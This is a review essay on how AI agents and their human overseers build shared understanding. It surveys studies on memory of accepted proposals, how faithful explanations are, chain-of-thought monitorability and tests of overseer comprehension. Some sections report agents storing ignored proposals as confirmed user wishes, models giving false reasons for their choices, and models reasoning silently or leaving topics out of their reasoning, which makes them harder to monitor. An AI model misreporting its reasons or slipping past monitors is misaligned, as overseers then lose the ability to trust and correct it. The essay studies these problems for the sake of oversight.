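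The best hedges required that knowledge, since the researchers used the right answers to place them. The model's own uncertainty was a poor substitute for those answers. It rose when instructions were vague, but hardly changed when the researchers added similar pieces to the board, even though those pieces caused many more errors. The model chose wrong pieces almost as confidently as right ones. The clinic's agent could make the same kind of mistake with "the same rule" if it found one rule that fitted and its confidence did not reflect that another also fitted.

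### Remembering what both parties accepted

Common ground also has to last from one session to the next. Suppose the clinic's agent suggests applying the 24-hour rule to physiotherapy, and the manager changes the subject. If the agent applies the rule to physiotherapy in a later session, it is treating its own suggestion as her instruction.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* tests for this error with pairs of long conversation histories. In both histories, the assistant makes the same proposal, such as turning down future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts it in one history and ignores it in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the proposal, and otherwise ask the user. An assistant scores a point only if it gets both cases right, so one that always acts or always asks scores nothing.

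The researchers combined four small, inexpensive models with four memory systems, and no combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. When the models were given the entire history instead, they scored 3–14%. Some of the same memory systems did well on tests of facts and preferences. With the same model, MemOS scored 75% on a test of updated knowledge but 11% on this one.

A low score can come mostly from mistakes other than acting without permission. Alibaba's Qwen model, with a memory system called Mem0, got 13% of the pairs right but carried out only 26% of the ignored proposals. Most of its failures must have had other causes, such as asking again about something the user had already accepted, which is annoying but much safer.

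The stored records are more worrying because, in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86–100% of the ignored proposals that reached memory were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user. If an overseer later asked the agent why it had acted, it might well say that she had wanted it to. Adding a separate ledger of who proposed what and whether the user accepted it, along with a check before important actions, raised scores from 6% to 56% for a DeepSeek model and from 13% to 49% for Qwen when the full history was available.

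Acceptance is less clear in real conversations than in these histories. In WildChat, users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistants' proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. A ledger would need a rule for recording implicit acceptances. It would also need one for when a manager clicks "approve" on an agent's message that includes a suggestion for next month, since the click may not be meant to accept the suggestion.

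### When the AI asks first

Models have asked too few questions, so developers might reasonably make them ask more, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a side effect. In the study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements. An AI assistant recommended a plan for each decision, and two of the three plans broke one requirement. Half of the people first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan followed their answers.

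Those people felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the plan (55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and reported less need to double-check it. They accepted 76% of the correct plans unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, but also 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. The difference in acceptance rates between correct and faulty plans was about the same in both groups, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept a plan rather than worse at telling correct plans from faulty ones.

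Most of the extra acceptance of faulty plans involved errors on topics the assistant had asked about. For example, someone might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, and get a plan that respected this but scheduled the lock to arrive a week after the deadline. People accepted 60% of plans with this kind of error, but only 43% of plans whose error concerned something the assistant hadn't raised.

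Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes a topic feel settled, as successful grounding would. But a plan that follows someone's stated preference may also look more suitable, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by tailoring some plans to preferences that people gave on a form beforehand, without the assistant asking any questions.

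The agent could have prevented the clinic's Sunday mix-up by asking who handles weekend cancellations before it began work. It would then have written a different rule, and the manager's reading of "24 hours" would have mattered less. But after answering, she might have skimmed the part of the message about weekends, so the agent would still need to show her how it had used her answer.

### What a transcript leaves out

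A missing clarification doesn't prove that anyone misunderstood. The request may have been clear, or it may have been quicker to offer an answer and let the user correct it, as the principle of least collaborative effort would suggest. An acknowledgement doesn't prove understanding either, as the puzzle chats show. If a user stops writing, the log usually can't show whether they were satisfied or gave up. Shaikh and colleagues could look for restarts only in WildChat, which records who each user is. Among people with several chats there, 10.7% of sessions restarted one from the previous half hour. Without the user records, each abandoned chat could have been mistaken for a success.

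Some misunderstandings don't show in a transcript, because both people think they have agreed. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system called Lua-Torch.

Liu and colleagues search for such cases by having a model read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions, which the participants then answer separately. Different answers may indicate a disagreement. In 18 real work meetings, questions from the best of three models exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. The three models together found 87, or nearly five per meeting. Some of these may be matters that nobody had thought about before being asked, which would still be a problem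 for a team about to start work.

Reading the transcript more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. On artificial dialogues with planted disagreements, GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of how many disagreements it found and how many of its questions were useful. It scored 84.4 when it also received the speakers' private goals, assumptions and thoughts. An agent that rereads its chat with the clinic manager lacks the same kind of information, because she never stated her assumption about working days there. The meetings were between people, so the rate of hidden disagreement between overseers and AI agents remains unknown.

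### Whether the person understands the AI

Apart from the meetings, these studies mostly concern whether the AI has understood the person. An overseer also needs to understand the AI, and evidence that the AI understands people is only weak evidence that they understand it. Shaikh and colleagues had no specific category for an assistant checking whether the user has understood its answer. A log of the manager's exchange would contain a request, an explanation and "looks good", with no repairs, and would count as a success.

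In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on AI systems. They had eight current models carry out research and business projects for a scripted requester, who saw only the agent's replies, not its work. A reply failed if it mentioned something the requester had no way to interpret, didn't answer the request or was in the wrong language. Of 480 replies, 54% failed, with rates ranging from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5.

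Failed replies often referred to material the requester had never seen, or used names the agent had made up while working. One reply cited "R07", the number under which the agent had retrieved a paper. More than half of the invented names first appeared in the agent's files, notes or commands. Replies after longer stretches of work, when requesters had the most to catch up on, failed more often (70%) than replies that involved no tools (48%).

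Another language model, playing the requester, judged the replies. The standard was strict, because one unexplained name was enough to fail a reply, while a real requester could ask what "R07" means. But five human annotators agreed with the model's verdicts reasonably well. They also spent longer on the replies that most of them marked as failing, with a median of 85 seconds compared with 50 for the others.

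Telling the agents that the requester hadn't seen their work made almost no difference. A list of what the reply must contain, including a definition of every unfamiliar name, cut failures from 52% to 43% on a subset of the replies, and a rewrite by a second model cut them to 36%. Jiang and colleagues also found fewer factual errors and omissions after both changes.

These remedies help a requester who knows that she is lost, but not one who misreads familiar words, as the clinic manager did.

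## Whether explanations predict what the AI does

If the agent actually copied its 24-hour limit from the reminder setting, the clinic manager can read its message correctly and still be wrong about the agent. Reading more carefully wouldn't help, because the explanation itself is faulty.

Researchers look for faults in explanations by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation predicts the AI's output on changed inputs.

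### How the test works

The test needs a predictor, who can be a person or another AI model, and pairs of similar inputs. For the clinic it could go like this:

1. The agent gets the original request, chooses a 24-hour limit and explains that patients may not see a text in time.
2. A researcher changes the input, for example by moving the reminders to 72 hours before the appointment.
3. The manager sees both requests and the agent's original choice, but not the explanation. She predicts whether the agent will choose 24 hours again.
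4. She reads the explanation and makes a new prediction.
5. The agent gets the changed request afresh, and the researcher compares its choice with her two predictions.

One pair of inputs proves little, so researchers repeat this many times and compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use two formulas:

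simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised simulatability gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose the manager makes predictions about 50 changed requests. She gets 30 right without the explanations (60%) and 36 right with them (72%), a gain of 12 percentage points. Without the explanations she was wrong 40% of the time, so the normalised gain is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30. Overall, the explanations reduced her errors by 30%, though she might have corrected ten wrong predictions and changed four right ones to wrong. A negative gain would mean she predicted better without the explanations.

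Normalising makes easy and hard sets of questions comparable, but it can make a small improvement look large. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30. Some models also can't reach a score of 1, because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues measured a normalised gain of 0.36 for one model, Qwen3-32B, and estimated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would score only 0.78.

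The result also depends on which inputs the researchers change. If the reminders stay at 24 hours in all 50 requests, the story about unread texts may predict the agent's choices very well despite being false. Mayne and colleagues call their normalised gain a measure of faithfulness, but a high score shows only that the explanations helped predict a model's answers on the inputs tried. If the researchers change the input too much, even a reader who understands the explanation perfectly may be unable to predict the model's answer. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier, and the predictor must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

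### Predicting decisions about patients and employees

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. A typical question described a patient's age, chest pain and test results and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Another described an employee and asked whether they would soon leave. The researchers paired these questions with changed versions, which in most datasets used another real record that differed in one or two details. Five AI models then made predictions about 7,000 pairs.

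Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11–37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' reasoning text instead of explanations written for users.

The benefit varied a lot by subject, with a normalised gain of 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A reader relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

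In 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For the leading models, the figure was about 7%. It isn't clear how many of these predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, but a second reader would have helped little in these cases. Despite the example of the men and women, Mayne and colleagues found no general sign that the models were hiding bias. In questions about people's income, explanations misled predictors more often when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. More likely, the models struggled to put a complicated judgment into words.

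Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that only the model itself has.

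The substitutes did nearly as well, though. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading any sensible account of why the answer might be yes or no. The comparison also somewhat favored the models' own explanations, because each substitute apparently came from another model explaining its own answer. An outside explainer that had studied the target model's past decisions might have matched the model's own explanations.

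### When people make the predictions

Human overseers may use explanations differently than AI models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions that needed some general knowledge. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

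With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth write that explanations consistently improved people's predictions, but a two-point gain could be chance, and accuracy didn't rise for every type of follow-up. The increase in confidence is much larger. Some of it may come from seeing each question twice, which the study can't rule out because no group answered twice without an explanation. Still, we would expect confidence to rise more than accuracy if explanations produced an illusion of understanding.

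People did worst when the follow-up changed an assumption behind the original question, for example by replacing a king of France with a president. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without the explanation and 40% with it, while coin tosses would have gotten about 50% right. One volunteer noted that the explanation applied only "if all conditions align", and couldn't tell what GPT-4 would say once a condition had changed. Explanations tend to give the reasons for an answer but leave out what would change it, which a manager needs to know before she sends an agent to a different clinic.

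Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but they could also distract. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer inferred that it would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

AI predictors appeared to gain far more from the explanations. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But the weaker model had scored only 40.5% without explanations on one type of yes-or-no question, probably because it could decline to guess, which counted against it. Part of its gain may just come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so AI predictors are a poor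 substitute for human ones here.

The form of the explanation made little difference. Step-by-step reasoning improved the weaker model's accuracy by 30.2 points, and a justification written after the answer improved it by 31.5. For the stronger model, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. An overseer who wants to predict an AI's next answer may therefore do about as well by reading a short justification as by reading the step-by-step reasoning.

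### Explaining unusual behaviour

A coding agent produces programs and messages, and it is harder to say whether someone has predicted a whole message than a yes-or-no answer. Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem for their measure. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid this problem by asking about one feature of the text at a time. They searched AI models' replies, mostly to real users' requests, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the requests to find out what had caused it.

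In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, was explaining a short program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma usually claimed that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but it gives numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names had misled it, even though it often traced the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range.

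A predictor in these tests reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then judges whether the edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They left out the cases in between.

Karvonen and colleagues had two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, explain their own unexpected behaviour. None of five AI predictors did better with these explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained both models on thousands of their own investigations, each pairing a likely cause with the edits that supported it. The trained explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations were specific and confident but often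 wrong, and strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

Training a model to disclose an influence doesn't guarantee that the disclosure is informative. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking the model to judge a moral dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion. After training, it cited the opinion as an influence in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. Neither version's explanations would have given a reader much help in telling these cases apart. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and 31% of the cases where it hadn't.

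Reasoning text can be misleading in the same way. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning text gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues gave AI predictors three tools that turn a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none of the tools improved their predictions either. The outputs usually referred to both the part of the request that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other.

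### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the AI did | What predictors saw without the explanation | Who predicted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Yes-or-no decisions, mostly about structured records | Both questions and a yes-or-no answer | Five AI models | Up 4–11 points |
| Hong and Roth | Yes-or-no general knowledge | Both questions and a yes-or-no answer | 28 people | Up 2 points |
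| Hong and Roth | Yes-or-no general knowledge | Both questions and a yes-or-no answer | Two AI models | Up about 15 and 30 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues, untrained explanations | Unusual behaviour in free text | The whole conversation and a proposed edit | Five AI models | No gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues, trained explanations | Unusual behaviour in free text | The whole conversation and a proposed edit | Five AI models | Up for weak predictors, down for strong ones |

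Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. This seems right but incomplete. A patient's record lists a handful of factors, and an explanation that names the two or three most important ones is already useful. The unusual behaviour was included in the study because it had no obvious reason, so a model that gives an ordinary, sensible reason will often be wrong. The edits that made no difference had also looked promising to the AI investigator, so a plausible explanation could easily point to the wrong edit.

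The predictors' existing knowledge probably matters as well. A predictor who has seen only the word "yes" can learn a lot from a paragraph of reasons. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors had the model's entire reply, which often included its working. In their test of the tools, Claude Opus 4.8 judged nearly three quarters of the proposed edits correctly from the conversation alone. This could account for much of the lack of benefit, though not for the harm that the trained explanations did.

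Weak explainers are a less likely cause, because Qwen3.5-397B is newer and far larger than Qwen3-32B, whose explanations produced nearly the highest gain in the study by Mayne and colleagues. To separate the remaining causes, researchers could have one model explain both kinds of behaviour, and show some predictors its full reply and others only the result.

The two studies also disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. These were small models, and such a test could have missed an advantage as small as the one Mayne and colleagues found. But neither result gives an overseer much reason to treat an agent as the authority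 on its own behaviour, because another model trained on the agent's record might predict that behaviour about as well.

### Whether reasoning text has to be an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text is not an explanation of a model's computation, because a model can reach an answer by a route that the text never mentions. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) makes the same point. Studies of this kind plant a cue in the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the reasoning text mentions it when the model uses it. Mayne and colleagues object to this way of measuring unfaithfulness because newer models follow such cues less often, so the tests will find fewer problems even if the explanations get no better. They still accept that unfaithfulness is widespread.

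A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring an AI system even if it is an incomplete account of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. On this definition, a monitor checking whether an agent is about to delete a database only needs the text to mention the deletion when the agent is planning one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* similarly recommends the method alongside other safeguards, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

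This reply works well for questions about what an agent will do, but less well for questions about why, which the definition also covers. The clinic agent's reasoning text might include a clear statement that the program will text patients on Sundays, and the manager could act on that without knowing anything else about the agent. But if the text leaves out the reminder setting, it would give the manager enough information for this week's approval but not enough to predict the limit at the sister clinic.

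Being informative on average may also be too low a standard. An explanation that removes a third of a reader's errors is useful when a mistake means one double-booked appointment, but Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average offers little assurance where the worst case matters. They also acknowledge that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so it is unknown how the results carry over to a model that is trying to hide something.

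### Reasoning that is never written down

Reasoning text can inform overseers only about the reasoning a model writes down, and models can increasingly reason without writing. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without written working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take the student up to about six minutes this way.

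*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate test on a wider range of tasks, estimates how long a person would need for the tasks on which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. An earlier forecast from the same test suite, based on models up to April 2026, was that this figure could pass seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, likewise say that some properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

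The trend comes partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's study of model training found that models reason better without writing out their steps when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Developers can't easily avoid this side effect by leaving out one unusual technique, because better text prediction is one of their main goals.

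OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning text. This suggests that overseers are missing something, which the ability to reason silently wouldn't show by itself, because a model with that ability might still write everything down.

Models are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as reassuring. Within months, OpenAI reported that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found a similar improvement when it told models to leave a topic out of their reasoning, although the models still struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives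 no figures for how often models leave topics out in ordinary use.

So there is no particular reason to think the clinic's agent would hide how it chose its limit. It may not have needed to write the choice down. A person could settle on 24 hours in a minute or two, and even before Astra, AI models could do that much reasoning without writing it out. The harder parts of the job, such as tracing how the booking program stores a cancelled slot, are more likely to leave a written trail. An overseer could therefore read pages of careful work on the code and find nothing about the one decision she is responsible for.

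### The overseer's half of common ground

The manager can still share a good deal of understanding with the agent. They can both accept that the limit is 24 hours by the clock, which somebody can check against the program, and that patients may not see a late text, which she can judge from her own experience. But neither the message nor any number of questions about it can give her good evidence that the agent chose 24 hours for this reason. If the agent never wrote the choice down, it generates its answer to "why 24?" when asked, and there is no earlier record to compare it with.

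An overseer would do better to accept the AI's reason as an argument for the rule, but not as a fact about the AI. People rarely make this distinction in practice, and Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident in their predictions after reading explanations, even though the predictions barely improved.

When she relies on the agent in new conditions, a trial run is better evidence than a longer explanation. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 edits and repeated runs of each, at one or two dollars. Their models answered single requests, so repeating a long coding job would cost more, but one run with the reminders set to 72 hours should still be affordable.

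No trial run can answer some questions about a model. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The only evidence then may be the model's own account or a reading of its internal activity. In their experiments, neither reliably improved predictions, even for behaviour whose causes they could check.

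## Ways to test whether an overseer has understood

Somebody has to test the clinic manager to find out how well she has understood the agent's message. A trial run with the reminders set to 72 hours would only give her information about the agent. The table lists six ways to test her, ordered from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest.

| Test | What it detects | How someone can pass without understanding | Cost |
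|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Confusion that the overseer has noticed | By feeling sure of a wrong reading | Seconds |
| Acknowledgement, such as "looks good" | Whether the message arrived and raised no obvious objection | By skimming it | Almost nothing |
| Explain-back | Misreadings that show in the overseer's own wording | By rearranging the original words, or by staying vague | A few minutes, and someone able to judge the answer |
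| Locating a planted error | Whether the overseer checks the explanation against other things she knows | By spotting a clumsy inconsistency, or by objecting to everything | Writing realistic errors and keeping them out of real work |
| Predicting the AI on new cases | Whether the overseer's idea of the system leads her to expect the right things | By using common sense | Writing many cases and running the AI on them |
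| Using the reasoning on a new problem | Whether the overseer can work with the argument herself | By solving the problem in another way | Devising a problem and a standard for good answers |

The order of the six tests roughly extends Clark and Schaefer's ranking of the evidence listeners give that they have understood. The order is partly a judgment, because nobody seems to have given all six tests to the same people. A strong test done carelessly can also be worse than a weaker one done carefully.

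### Why self-ratings fail

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper, sets out their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and had them rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. People then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they wrote their explanations. They overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

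People can easily tell whether they know a country's capital, but it is hard to know in advance what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also misjudge their understanding because they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. If asked whether she understands the booking program, the clinic manager may think of the hundreds of appointments she has booked with it and say yes.

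Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to explanations of an AI system. Participants played private lenders looking at a table of 16 loan requests, each with the AI's estimate of the borrower's risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant understanding the relative importance of these facts, and 7 meant also understanding how they interact. One group of 107 people took part online, and another 40 did so with a researcher watching by video.

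| When people rated their understanding | Online group | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got an average of 2.66 of the eight predictions right and the supervised group 2.85, while guessing would have given 1.86. If people either knew an answer or guessed it, they knew roughly one answer in seven. Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone's understanding before the explanations, so the explanations may have taught people something. But the online group rated their own understanding lower at the end than they had before seeing any explanation.

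Answering the prediction questions hardly changed people's confidence, but seeing their results did. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, which spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group. A company that tests its overseers should therefore show them their results, because a test alone may not change their confidence. Some final ratings may be too low, because scoring two out of eight would discourage most people.

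*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people's opinions of explanations can be used to tell useful ones from empty ones. In the study, 189 Americans chose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. One third received nothing else. Another third also got an empty explanation from an AI agent, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run." The rest got a useful one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new scenarios without help.

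People who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those with empty explanations and 2.87 for those with none. They did significantly better than people with empty explanations, but not significantly better than people with none. They did earn significantly more bonus pay than people with no explanations, though the bonus rewarded only answers less than four years out. People were about equally satisfied with the agent whichever kind of explanation it gave, and a statistical test showed that any difference was less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

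Besides measuring satisfaction, Shymanski and colleagues asked people whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. The useful explanations got slightly higher ratings, but the difference could be due to chance. People who gave higher ratings also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). Self-ratings therefore contain some information about who has understood, but not enough for a company to judge whether its explanations work.

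Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood more but had mixed effects on how well they understood when tested. Researchers still use self-ratings, probably because they are easy to collect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts about AI systems, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points out of 5 and perceived trust by 0.26. The researchers did not test whether people read the charts more accurately. The gain was largest for those with the least experience of such charts, who may also be the least able to notice a misreading.

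A low self-rating is still worth acting on. A manager who rates her understanding at 2 out of 7 has noticed a problem, and the agent can ask what it is. If she rates it at 6, the agent learns little more than it would from "looks good".

### Asking the overseer to explain it back

Explain-back requires the overseer to restate an explanation in their own words, and that restatement can be wrong. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried it with 85 students and recent graduates, who used a language model to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle. One group had a standard assistant that gave complete answers. In the explain-back group, the assistant asked people to restate its answer and then corrected them. A third group got counterarguments, and a fourth got guided hints towards the next step without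 the solution.

People using the standard assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 on an open question about it. Those using explain-back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. When both scales are converted to 0–100, ratings exceeded scores by 28 points with the standard assistant and by 4 points with explain-back. These gaps aren't exact measures of overconfidence, because someone who gives a rating of 5 doesn't necessarily expect full marks, but the smaller gap with explain-back is encouraging.

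The difference in scores was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only guided hints significantly improved scores, and only on the puzzle, where the group given hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than the group with the standard assistant. On the concept, the hint group's lead was about half as large and could be due to chance.

Even the significant result may not be due to the hints alone, because all three redesigned assistants also gave shorter answers than the standard one and added quizzes and summaries. People in the explain-back group restated something only about once per task, and some didn't realise that they were supposed to. One person described scrolling up to the original answer to check their restatement, which is a sensible way to learn but makes the restatement weaker evidence of what they had understood.

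Clinicians have used explain-back for much longer, and call it teach-back. A nurse explains to a parent how to give a medicine, the parent repeats it in their own words, and the nurse explains again if something is wrong. *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management* describes repeating this cycle until the two reach a shared understanding. Teach-back is a fairly direct application of grounding, although its purpose is to check how clearly the nurse explained, not to test the parent.

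Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit, supported with moderate certainty, was that caregivers gave children's medicines more accurately and safely. The evidence was weaker for better knowledge and weaker still for caregivers' confidence in their own abilities. No trial's main results had a low risk of bias. The trials also combined teach-back with other help. In one emergency department, parents also got plain language, simpler leaflets and a standard dosing syringe, any of which could have prevented dosing errors.

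Results for adults are also mixed. Şenol and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which the effects on knowledge varied. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a broader review of how hospitals have used the method, found fairly consistent improvements in knowledge and self-care but less consistent improvements in readmissions. The trials give some reason to expect that explain-back would help overseers, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the restatement itself.

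For practical skills, nurses can use a variant called show-back, in which the parent measures out a dose instead of describing it. This would suit the clinic manager better. If the agent asked her to explain the rule, she might write that late cancellations go to reception because patients may not see a text in time. That is correct and in her own words, but it fits both readings of "24 hours". If the agent asked her to show where a particular Sunday cancellation would go, she couldn't answer without choosing one of the readings.

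A nurse also knows the right dose, whereas an agent that misreports its own reasons will confirm an overseer's accurate restatement of those false reasons. Someone must also judge the restatement. A language model can do this cheaply, but standards may vary widely between models.

### Examining without giving away the answer

In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2004) defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to the other. He warns that people's confidence that they have understood can badly mislead them, so success has to be judged by some other sign. *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) proposes that the two parties follow the explanation with an *examination dialogue*, which tests whether the transfer has taken place.

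In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, Bex and Walton (2011) turn this into formal rules. After each explanation, the listener must indicate whether she understands. If she isn't satisfied, she can probe the explanation for inconsistencies until it either holds up or collapses, so the dialogue doesn't have to end with a bare statement that she understands. In this version, the examination tests the explanation rather than the listener.

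The agent has to question the manager overseeing it to find out what she has understood, and she has to question the agent to find out whether its account is consistent.

Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, worked out practical rules for an AI that examines physics students. Applied to the manager, an examination might go like this:

1. The agent asks her to commit to a prediction. A patient with an appointment at 3 p.m. on Wednesday cancels at noon on Tuesday. She says that the slot will go to the waiting list, which is right.
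2. It asks her to explain why in her own words.
3. It quotes her explanation back to her and changes one thing. The appointment is now on Monday and the patient cancels on Sunday.
4. It replies in the same neutral way whether she is right or wrong, and corrects her only at the end.

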